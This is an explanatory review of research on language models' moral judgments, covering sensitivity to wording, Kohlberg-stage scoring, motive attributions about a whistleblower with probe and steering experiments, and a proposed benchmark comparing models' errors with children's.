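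Telling the same events differently can change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask, "Am I the asshole?" One model rewrote the posts, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged them. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that there was too little information.

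| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same post judged again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from a smaller sample. Changes to the instructions still altered 19.4% of the verdicts from models that write out their reasoning before answering.

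Verdicts that no one was at fault were especially unstable. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across the whole set, narrators received slightly more blame when they defended themselves, whereas a model that simply flattered its user would have blamed them less.

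The effect of point of view is harder to interpret because the rewrites also removed the forum's own language. The first-person versions ended with "Am I at fault?", and the third-person versions called the narrator "the main person". "Asshole" is a thick word that suggests contempt for how someone treats others, whereas a person can be at fault through carelessness. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable answers to a different question, just as adults' answers changed when Nobes and colleagues asked about Kevin instead of about giving Rob a puppy. The change of question may also explain why the rewritten posts led to more verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault.

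It can't explain why moving the same instructions to another place had an effect, because the move changes neither the question nor the story. Without any instructions, models mostly gave supportive advice, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A separate model sorted this advice into verdicts. Two people doing the same job agreed only 66% of the time, so the 55% figure is rough. The study also had no human judges for comparison, and people too might blame a stranger more readily than someone asking them for advice.

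These results mean that a test of moral words needs more than one wording of each story. If a model calls Mia mean in one version of a story but not in another, an error profile based on only one version would partly reflect how that version was phrased.

### Why a mature answer isn't a stage of development

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg classified people's moral reasoning into six stages according to the reasons they gave. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. At stages 1 and 2, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, they appeal to what others expect and to rules. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights.

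In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other language models assign a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

| Stage | Models' answers | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Larger models scored slightly higher, but the lowest average was still 5.00. Asking a model to reason step by step or answer as a moral philosopher made no reliable difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training teaches models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development such talk usually reflects.

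The table alone can't establish that most models are more morally mature than most adults, because Kohlberg's stages describe a sequence. A person at stage 5 is supposed to have reasoned in simpler ways first and found them inadequate. Kasat and colleagues tested only finished models, and a small model isn't an earlier version of a large one. To look for a sequence, they would have needed to test checkpoints from a single model's training.

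A model can also produce a stage 5 answer without reasoning its way to it. Heinz's dilemma has appeared in textbooks for decades, often with sample answers for each stage. Post-training rewards answers that mention rights and dignity, the same features that lead a judge to assign a high stage. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their interpretation potentially circular. The judges were language models with similar post-training, and no human scorers checked their scores.

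The human figures are also shaky. Kasat and colleagues name the Moral Machine experiment as one source for them, but that experiment collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare and didn't sort anyone into stages.

Kasat and colleagues think their best evidence is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage. If a model's reasons don't match its choices, the reasons are a poor guide to how it decides. However, Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, and people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, so a choice alone probably doesn't belong to any stage. The researchers also emphasize that models stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, and conclude that the models weren't responding to the problems. But two answers can both appeal to principles while addressing quite different problems.

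A model's stated reasons may make it seem more capable than its judgments do, whereas a five-year-old may judge a well-meaning boy kindly but be unable to explain why. To find out whether a model uses the principle it states, researchers could change the story so that the principle requires a different verdict, and see whether the model's verdict changes. For example, a model that appeals to justice when it supports releasing wrongfully convicted prisoners should oppose releasing guilty ones.

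## How language models explain a whistleblower's motives

Most of the stories in earlier sections state a character's motive or leave little doubt about it, but in everyday life people usually have to guess. When a doctor reports a colleague for fraud, one observer may think the doctor acted out of duty and another out of a grudge, and they may then describe the doctor's character quite differently.

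*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) examines whether language models make the same guesses about motives as people. It uses a story from an earlier German study. The reader imagines being a physician at a hospital where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for more treatment than patients received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In one version, Dr Bauer tells nobody. In the other three, Dr Bauer tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. None of the versions gives Dr Bauer's reasons.

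After reading one version, people rated 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each motive had three statements, such as:

- Duty: Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing.
- Concern for others: Dr Bauer wanted to help others.
- Self-interest: Dr Bauer wanted to gain an advantage.
- Hostility: Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate others.

People also rated Dr Bauer on 16 traits, including "honest", "kind", "fair" and "courageous", and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score for moral character. Most of the 16 are thick trait words, but all are favourable, so we can't tell from a low rating for "kind" whether someone would call Dr Bauer mean. The average also hides differences between the traits, since a doctor who goes to the press out of spite might be courageous but not kind.

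Wu and Dreher compared five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b) with two groups of people. One group of 125 read about the fraud as something that had just happened on their own team, and another of 742 read about it as something they had heard of later. Each model rated each version of the story 200 times with each group's wording, each time answering as a German of a particular age, gender and student status.

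### Similar verdicts, different motives

People thought best of Dr Bauer for telling the hospital and worst for staying silent, and the models' character ratings followed much the same order. The correlations between the models' averages and people's ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 for the first group and from 0.75 to 0.94 for the second. But each correlation compares only four averages, so it can be high even if a model misses an important contrast. Llama's correlation with the first group was 0.92, yet it rated the silent doctor (4.09) and the one who went to the press (4.08) almost equally, while people gave them 2.70 and 3.38.

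The motive ratings differed much more. The table uses the first group's wording and shows how the ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud to anyone instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
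| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People saw a doctor who reported the fraud as more dutiful and somewhat more hostile, but no more concerned for others. All five models rated the doctor as more concerned for others. Across all versions of the story, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did, and hostility 1.07 points lower.

Part of the difference may come from who counts as "others". Staying silent helps Dr Schmitt and reporting the fraud hurts Dr Schmitt, so someone who includes colleagues has a reason to give both doctors a middling score. People gave the silent doctor 3.24 for concern for others and the doctor who told the hospital 3.38. The models' scores may mainly reflect concern for patients and the public.

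This ambiguity can't explain the gap between people's and models' ratings of hostility, which was widest when Dr Bauer went to the press. In that case, people in the first group rated hostility at 3.68, while the models' averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.63. A newspaper story publicly humiliates Dr Schmitt, and people seem to have suspected that Dr Bauer partly intended this.

Gemini and gpt-oss-120b rated the motives of the doctor who spoke up more favorably than people did, but rated the silent doctor's motives less favorably. They gave the silent doctor 4.78 and 4.64 for self-interest, compared with 3.80 from people.

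### How much hostility counts against character

The models' ratings of hostile motives were also less closely related to their judgments of character than people's were. Among people who read the same version and gave the same ratings for the other motives, an extra point of hostility went with a character score 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most of the models, the change in character score ranged from a drop of 0.07 to a rise of 0.01. The link was reliably weaker than in people for four of the five models, all except Gemini. When Wu and Dreher repeated the test with samples of models' answers as small as the human groups, the difference almost always held for DeepSeek and gpt-oss-120b, but held in only 59% of the samples for GPT-4o.

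Someone who gives little weight to spite when deciding whether a person is "kind" is misusing the word. But spite matters much less to whether someone is honest or courageous, and the average of 16 traits can't show which words the models treated differently. The models also rarely gave high ratings for hostility, so there was little variation for estimating its effect. Each model produced all its ratings in one reply, so the link between its motive and character ratings doesn't show that it guessed the motive first and then judged the character.

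The models' answers varied little in other ways too. Each model gave all three statements about duty the highest score in 45% to 71% of its replies. A difference of almost 16 years in the imagined respondent's age never changed a model's motive ratings by more than 0.22 points. Two hundred replies from one model therefore resemble 200 answers from one rater more than answers from 200 different people.

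The results show that a model can agree with adults about someone's character but give a different account of why the person acted. This difference isn't an error in the way that calling an honest mistake a lie is, because nobody knows why Dr Bauer acted, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers.

### Hidden malice or missing malice?

A model may give hostility a low rating because its activations contain little sign of a hostile motive, or because they contain a clear sign that doesn't affect the answer, for example if post-training has discouraged the model from accusing people. Similarly, a high rating for duty may match the signs of duty in the activations or overstate them.

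*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, a follow-up by Wu and Fan Shi, tried to distinguish between these explanations in Gemma 4 12B, a small model whose activations researchers can examine. The study also collected ratings from four recent Claude models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. This time, each request contained only one statement about motives, so the ratings couldn't influence one another.

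The table compares these models' ratings with people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud. Gemma's range for hostility also covers the silent doctor.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 higher | 0.59 to 1.59 higher |
| Duty, if Dr Bauer went to the press | 1.36 higher | 0.47 to 1.21 higher |
| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.10 to 1.46 lower |
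| Hostility | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.08 to 1.71 lower |

The Claude models showed much the same pattern as the five older models, though some of their differences from people were very small. For duty, the Claude models were within 0.4 points of people when Dr Bauer told the hospital or the authorities.

### Putting activations and ratings on one scale

A linear probe gives a number that has no natural relation to a rating from 1 to 6. To compare them, Wu and Shi needed a common scale, which they built in four steps:

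1. They wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, one for each motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a forbidden dog. He does it because he thinks people should follow rules, because the dog is alone all day, because he hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants revenge for an argument about noise.
2. For each motive, they trained a probe to recognise the texts that stated it. The probe used Gemma's activations at the point where the model was about to give its rating.
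3. They gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer and took two readings at that same point. One was the probe's output. The other was the model's rating, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the digits 1 to 6.
4. They converted both readings to a scale on which 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. They treated duty and hostility as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest.

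For example, suppose Gemma rates hostility at 3.5 on average for the spiteful texts and at 1 for the dutiful ones. A rating of 1.5 for Dr Bauer is then a fifth of the way from 1 to 3.5, which gives 0.2 on the common scale. Readings can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

The model's rating should be lower than the probe's reading if the model were holding back a motive, and higher if it were overstating one. Before the final run, the researchers registered a plan to test this in the versions where Dr Bauer told the hospital or the authorities.

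| Motive | Hospital: probe | Hospital: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The probes detected little hostility or self-interest, and the ratings for both were about equally low. The ratings for duty and concern for others were much higher than the probes' readings. Wu and Shi conclude that malice is largely absent from the activations as well as the answers, and that the model adds some of the duty and concern for others when it answers.

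### Is the malice really missing?

To check that low readings didn't simply reflect a failure to detect hostility, Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. The hostility probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the rating rose too. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason to resent Dr Schmitt raised the probe's reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. So the probe can detect hostility even when the story only implies it.

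The hostility ratings were 0.12 and 0.15 below the probe's readings, which is the direction we would expect if Gemma were underreporting hostility. But these gaps were statistically indistinguishable from zero and smaller than the effect of the one sentence about resentment. If Gemma underreports any hostility that this probe can detect, it does so only slightly.

The result for self-interest is weaker. When a sentence said that the two doctors were competing for a position, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The probe seems to have missed a self-interested motive that affected the answer, and it could have missed others.

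### Is the virtue really overstated?

Gemma gave Dr Bauer a higher score for duty than it gave, on average, to people such as Tom whose sense of duty the text stated outright. This seems to support the claim that the model overstates duty, but "wanted to do the right thing" may simply fit reporting medical fraud better than reporting a dog. The rating could reflect how much good the act does, while the researchers designed the probe to respond only to the person's reason for acting. A gap between the rating and the probe's reading would then show that they measure different things, not that the rating overstates duty relative to the model's activations.

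For the silent doctor, the rating of concern for others was also higher than the probe's reading, by 0.92, because the rating stayed near zero while the probe's reading fell far below it. So the gap doesn't appear only when the model describes someone who did something admirable.

Wu and Shi acknowledge that each probe reads only one direction in the activations, so the model may still contain other information about the motive when a reading is near zero. They also tried two other ways of choosing the zero point of the scale, and the results for duty, concern for others and hostility stayed much the same.

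### Explaining the act in free text

A rating scale lists possible motives in advance. To find out which motives people and Gemma would mention unprompted, Wu and Shi used a similar story about Stephan, an insurance employee. He learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice, and either keeps quiet or reports it. In the earlier German study, 201 people had explained his behaviour in their own words. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the four endings. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

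Depending on the ending, people mentioned a hostile motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, and Gemma did so in 0% to 1%. Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues raised Gemma's rate to between 55% and 93%. With an equally long sentence about moving an armchair instead, the rate was between 0% and 7%, so the grudge caused the increase.

The format may explain part of the gap between people and Gemma. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, which left less room for a second, less flattering motive. But the grudge completions had the same limit and often mentioned hostility, so there was easily enough room to include it.

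When Stephan had a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma mentioned hostility in 69% of its completions even if he kept quiet. Hostility is an odd explanation for silence, which would normally protect the colleagues he resents. Perhaps he hoped they would get into worse trouble later, but the model may also have used the grudge to explain whatever he did next. No people read this version, so we don't know whether they would have explained his silence the same way.

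The models understate malice in both their ratings and their free-text answers, but they overstate virtue mainly in the ratings. When Stephan told the authorities, people mentioned duty in 74% of their free-text answers and concern for others in 54%, compared with 35% and 19% for Gemma. Gemma mentioned concern for others more often than people did only when he reported the matter inside the company (87% versus 49%).

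People's explanations of silence also suggest that "others" can include colleagues. About 53% of people thought Stephan kept quiet partly out of concern for someone else. Gemma gave such a reason in 13% of its completions and mentioned self-interest in all of them.

### Changing the activations

Wu and Shi tested whether the directions behind these readings affect the ratings by changing Gemma's activations at one layer, just before it answered. For hostility, they added a fraction of the difference between the average activations for spiteful and dutiful texts. They pushed self-interest up in the same way, and duty and concern for others down.

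| Motive they pushed | Fraction of the full difference at which its rating matched people's |
|---|---|
| Hostility | 0.88 |
| Self-interest | 0.92 |
| Concern for others | 0.27 |
| Duty | 0.90 |

The matches are not surprising, since the researchers searched for the fractions that would produce them. How the ratings changed is more informative. Three changed smoothly, but the rating for duty hardly moved until the push reached about 0.8 of the full difference, and then fell steeply. By the time the duty rating matched people's, the rating for concern for others was 0.81 points below theirs.

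The pushes also affected other motives. Pushing hostility up to people's level brought self-interest almost exactly to their level too, but Gemma's ratings of concern for others, already 0.53 points above people's, rose to 0.78 points above. A direction that represented only hostility should not have these effects. The directions do influence the ratings, but they probably represent more than the motives they are named after. No single push made Gemma's full set of ratings resemble people's.

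These measurements come from one model with 12 billion parameters. The Claude models' ratings look similar, but the reason might be different, and the researchers couldn't examine those models' activations. Both studies are preprints with the same lead author, and both rely on stories about whistleblowing and on ratings or answers from the same German research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported Wu's work on the second study but had no part in its design or analysis.

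### Is this the positivity bias that children show?

Young children and language models both seem less ready than adults to attribute malice. Children need more evidence before they call someone "mean", and models attribute less hostility to a whistleblower. But the two findings concern different judgments, and neither study of whistleblowers included children.

Children in Boseovski and Lee's experiments heard about Billy's bad behaviour and hesitated to conclude that he was a mean boy. The problem is almost reversed for a model given a text about Dr Bauer, because reporting fraud is usually good and only the motive could be bad. The model rarely attributes good behaviour to a bad motive.

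| | Children and Billy | Models and Dr Bauer |
|---|---|---|
| What they learn about | One or five good or bad acts | One act of reporting or staying silent |
| What they have to supply | What kind of boy he is | Why the doctor acted |
| What suggests a bias | "Mean" can require more acts than "nice" | Hostility ratings are lower than adults' |
| Did adults judge the same story? | No | Yes |

Some of the research Boseovski reviews is closer to the whistleblower studies because it concerns what someone had in mind. In one experiment, children from kindergarten to fourth grade were reluctant to say a character had acted intentionally, even after three examples of bad behaviour. But the children were excusing plainly bad behaviour, whereas the models gave a generous explanation of behaviour that most people approve of.

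The children's bias also seems broader. Preschoolers may assume, for example, that a clever child is good at sport too. The models' positive bias depended more on what the person did. Gemma scored the silent doctor lower than people did on duty and concern for others, as well as on the two bad motives. That looks more like a strong association between whistleblowing and virtue than a bias in everyone's favour.

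Children may also hold on to a good opinion more firmly than Gemma does. Boseovski describes a study in which three- to six-year-olds tended to judge someone favourably even when several observers agreed on something negative. Gemma started mentioning hostility after just one sentence about a grudge. But a grudge is direct evidence about a motive, unlike other people's opinions. Nelson's three-year-olds also took a bad motive into account when it was obvious in the story, so children might respond to Stephan's grudge much as Gemma did.

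The likely causes also differ, although nobody has established them for either children or models. The proposed evolutionary benefit of children's optimism has no obvious equivalent in a language model. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer charitable ones, post-training could affect the model much as parents' favourable talk may affect children. Wu and Dreher mention post-training as a possible cause, along with the training text and how models interpret the questions and use rating scales.

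The follow-up also tested Gemma before post-training, but the results did little to decide between these explanations. The pretrained model's ratings hardly distinguished texts that stated a motive from texts that stated its opposite, much like those of the pretrained models in the research on the Knobe effect. Its activations showed no more sign of hostility than the finished model's. This is slight evidence against the idea that post-training removed the malice, but the hostility probe passed the researchers' checks in only two of the pretrained model's layers.

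## How to compare a model's errors with a child's

No published benchmark seems to score language models against the errors that children make with moral words, though one could easily have gone unnoticed because research on models' moral judgments is growing fast. Snoswell and colleagues found 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025, with the number doubling about every 14 months. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or people recruited online. Such a score treats all errors alike, whether or not a child would make them.

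In the closest existing test, Kosoy and colleagues gave LaMDA a set of experiments used with children. They scored it by how many answers it got right, which makes sense for tasks that children pass. But a model that called an honest mistake a lie, as many young children do, would lose points even though its error matched theirs.

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the developmental psychologist Michael Frank calls for "synchronized evaluation", in which children and models do comparable tasks. He points out that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with a lot of support. He mentions two attempts to make the tasks more comparable, a set of word-learning tasks called MEWL and a test of social understanding called the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Neither covers moral words, but the same approach would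 work for them.

### What the stories have to vary

A benchmark for "mean" could use stories like those about Mia and Ben's tower. The stories would vary in whether the tower falls, whether Mia meant to bring it down, and whether her motive is duty, kindness, gain or spite. That gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, or 160 stories if each is written for ten settings. If Mia didn't mean to bring the tower down, the motive is her reason for whatever else she was doing, such as adding a block to help Ben.

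Some combinations will be unusable. If Mia snatches Ben's hat out of spite and knocks the tower over by accident, adults may call her mean because of the hat. Adults' answers would show which stories to rewrite or leave out.

The stories should also vary something that makes no moral difference. In 2026, Haas and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing models' moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, they want tests to show whether a model can tell relevant considerations from irrelevant ones. For example, planning a surprise party can make it acceptable to lie to your spouse, whereas the day of the week has no bearing on it. Mia could likewise kick the tower on a Monday in one version of the story and on a Tuesday in another.

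Researchers would need to ask what Mia wanted to happen, whether it was a mean thing to do, whether she is a mean girl, and whether she did anything wrong. The first question checks whether the child or model understood the story. The others separate the word from the moral verdict, and the act from the person, a distinction that changed even adults' answers about Kevin and the puppy. Different children should get different questions because a child remembers the previous one, whereas a model can answer each in a new conversation.

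### Collecting the children's answers

Researchers can't take the children's side of the comparison from published studies, because each study uses its own stories and they mostly report percentages for each age group, not which stories each child got wrong. Researchers would have to give the new stories to children of several ages and to adults from the same community.

Collecting the children's answers would probably be the most expensive part. Children in the Boston museum study judged only two stories each. Even if each child could judge eight, getting 30 answers to one question about each of 160 stories would take 600 children per age group.

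The results about children would also have to be reliable. LaMDA's preference for helpers over hinderers, for example, matched what psychologists had reported in infants. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts the history of this finding in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In a 2007 experiment, infants nearly always chose a puppet that had pushed a climber uphill over one that had pushed it down. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, and found that infants had no preference when it bounced in both scenes. The first team disputed this, but a 2024 repetition of the original experiment in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. A model can therefore match a well-known finding about children that may be wrong.

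### Stories that a model can't have read

A model may do well, or badly, because the experiment was in its training data. Psychologists invented the word "blicket" so that no child would have heard it, but it has since become so common in research papers that Kosoy and colleagues had to replace it. Changing the words may not be enough, because a model could still recognise Piaget's story about the fifteen cups if the cups became plates. A benchmark therefore needs new plots, some of them kept private. Mitchell describes how the creator of ARC, a well-known set of visual puzzles, wrote 1,000 of them and published only 800.

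It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem", as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains. The problem also applies to childlike wrong answers, because textbooks describe how five-year-olds judge accidents. A simply worded story about blocks may resemble a textbook example closely enough for a model to continue it with the typical child's answer. Researchers could check for this by telling equivalent stories about adults in an office and seeing whether the errors remain.

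Invented trait words offer better protection. Suppose a researcher teaches the word "tavvy":

1. In four stories, someone breaks a thing out of spite, and the narrator calls that person tavvy. In four others, someone plays harmlessly, and the narrator says that this person isn't tavvy.
2. The learner then hears about an accident that breaks something and a spiteful attempt that fails, and says whether each person is tavvy.

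Damage and spite always occurred together in the first step, so no answer in the second step is wrong. The answers show which feature a learner relies on when the examples fit both. In another version, the narrator could say "Don't be so tavvy!" instead of using the word neutrally, to test whether hearing disapproval changes what the learner thinks the word applies to.

Children and models might both treat "tavvy" as a synonym for "mean", so a second invented word should name a trait that English has no word for, such as being kind only to people who have just lost a game. A large model can learn a new word from examples in its instructions, but Frank notes that this ability seems to appear only with very large amounts of training data. Small models and early checkpoints would therefore need some extra training on the examples.

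### How much each factor counts

One way to compare a model with a child is to measure how much weight each gives to damage, intention and motive. In a balanced set of stories, the weight of damage is the percentage of stories with damage for which the child or model uses "mean", minus the same percentage for stories without damage. The same calculation works for spite.

Lena and Omar, the imaginary children introduced at the start, show why an average weight isn't enough. Lena calls Mia mean if the tower falls or if Mia acts out of spite, while Omar does so only if both are true. The table shows how many percentage points each factor adds to their use of "mean" in the same twenty stories.

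| | Adults | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite, on average | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Damage, on average | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Damage, when there is no spite | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Damage, when there is spite | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Lena and Omar have the same average weights, so we can see how they differ only by calculating the effect of damage separately for stories with and without spite. With more factors, researchers would use logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from several factors at once, and would include combinations of factors.

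If the weight children give to damage and spite changes with age, researchers can check whether the weight a model gives them changes in the same direction during training. Children should give no weight to irrelevant details such as the day of the week. If a model does, or if it outputs "mean" more often whenever the word "cried" appears, its errors have a source that the children's don't.

### Which stories both get wrong

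Weights cover only the factors that researchers thought to vary. A second measure, error consistency, needs no theory about why a speaker goes wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to compare people with image-recognition networks. They counted how often two participants agreed, meaning that both passed an item or both failed it, and corrected this for chance:

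k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If one speaker passes a share p of the items and the other a share q, we would expect them to agree by chance on a share p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) of the items. A k of 1 means that the two fail exactly the same items, and a k of 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance.

In an invented example, a group of five-year-olds and two models judge the same 40 stories, and each passes 28 of them, or 70%. The group passes a story if most of the children answer as adults do. Expected agreement between the group and either model is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

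| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories passed | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Errors shared with the children | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Stories that model and children both pass | 25 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 34 of 40 = 0.85 | 24 of 40 = 0.60 |
| k | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The scores are equal, but the errors differ. Model A fails mostly on items the children also get wrong. Model B shares four errors with the children, when chance would produce between three and four. Lena and Omar each scored 15 out of 20 and shared no errors. Their k is −0.33, which means they agree less often than chance would predict.

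Forty stories are enough to detect a resemblance as strong as Model A's, but not a weaker one. If two speakers each made 12 errors, and their errors were unrelated, they would share six or more by chance about 8% of the time, giving a k of at least 0.29.

The highest k we can expect between a model and children depends on how consistent children are with one another. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, the images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average k was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and a standard network. The network's errors were clearly unlike people's, but even a network that made errors as people do would be expected to reach a k of only about 0.33. If pairs of five-year-olds reach 0.3 on stories about meanness, a model's k with five-year-olds should be compared with 0.3.

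Geirhos and colleagues also criticise earlier research for combining participants before comparing errors. In a group of children like Lena and children like Omar, the majority answers could match neither kind of child. It would be better to compare the model with each child on the stories that child heard, and then average the results over hundreds of children.

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If two speakers get the same yes-or-no question about a story wrong, they have given the same answer. If the choices are "mean", "nice" and "neither", they may have given different wrong answers, so researchers should calculate agreement on the answers themselves.

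### Finding a model that makes mistakes

A finished model is no longer learning, and it may make too few errors to compare with a child's. A model that passed all 40 stories would have a k of exactly 0 with the children, because it would have no errors to share. Kosoy and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of post-training, removes the very mistakes that would be informative. They noted that LaMDA's developers had not used this method.

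Researchers could instead use checkpoints from pretraining, but an early one may not track the story at all. Its errors would then be random, and comparing them with a child's would be pointless. The comparison should use only checkpoints that correctly answer questions about what Mia wanted and whether the tower fell. There may be few that do this and still misuse "mean".

A failure may also be due more to the difficulty of the question than to the word being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, note that developmental psychologists have long had this problem. A child who understands a word may still fail because the task also requires a good memory, and a small model may fail because its training included few questions. One remedy is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "mean" and "kind" as the next word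 in "Kicking the tower was a very..."

The way a question is asked affects large models' answers too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that just moving the instructions changed more than a fifth of verdicts, and UAB Reporter describes research in which models gave opposite answers to a question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice. A test should therefore ask each question in several ways and count only the errors that appear in most of them.

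### Children have feedback, feelings and far less text

Frank estimates how much language people encounter and compares it with the training data of two older models. The figures for the models are in tokens, not words.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who reads regularly | Up to about 400 million |
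| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion |

In a later talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) estimated that models need at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children, and sometimes a million times as much. He suggests three reasons children need less: they may be born with some knowledge of objects and people, they see and touch what words refer to, and they take part in conversations. With moral words, children can also draw on feelings. A child who hears "that was mean" may be crying or looking at a friend who is.

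The differences between a language model and a child are a strong objection to any claim that the two learn in the same way, but a weaker objection to comparing their errors, because they would make a shared error interesting. If a model trained only on text called honest mistakes lies, as children do, that would show that a learner can make this error without ever having been scolded. Children might still make it for a different reason.

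Researchers can also make models more like children by training them on about as many words as a child hears. Frank warns that this may fail if the training text lacks realistic conversation, and that CHILDES, the best collection of it, is too small to train a large language model. One substitute is TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model. Small models trained on it do surprisingly well, but it would be a poor choice for this comparison because the small model would learn "mean" from how a much larger model uses it, and might copy that model's errors.

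### Whose usage is correct?

Reasonable adults can disagree about whether a moral word applies, and Snoswell and colleagues object to scoring models against a single right answer in such cases. Only 10 of the 69 papers they reviewed assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. When adults disagree about a story, researchers can compare how often adults and the model apply the word, instead of counting errors. If 60% of adults call Mia mean for taking Ben's blocks, a model that always calls her mean and one that never does both differ from the adults.

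Usage also differs between communities, as the children who shared treats in Germany, Namibia and Kenya showed. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues call this the "problem of pluralism" and suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort. Freire and colleagues use a similar name for a different problem, which is that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A model may therefore have no single pattern of errors. Researchers would have to say whose usage they are asking about and check that the model gives the same answers when asked again.

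### A shared concept or shared input?

A model that passes all these checks, weighs damage and spite as five-year-olds do, and fails the same stories might still not have the same concept of meanness. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). The same distinction applies to errors. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy, because two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list.

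When answers are noisy, a high k is not strictly necessary for a shared concept. Two children who understood "mean" identically would have a low k if both often lost track of the story. A low k therefore counts against a shared concept only if children agree with one another more than they agree with the model.

A high k could come from what the learners have heard and read. If adults mostly say "naughty" when something is broken, any learner that tracks which events go with the word will tend to apply it to accidents. The image-recognition networks may be an example. The highest k that Geirhos and colleagues observed, 0.79, was between two networks with quite different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Both had learned from the same photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the networks use similar strategies, but the shared photographs could be why they do.

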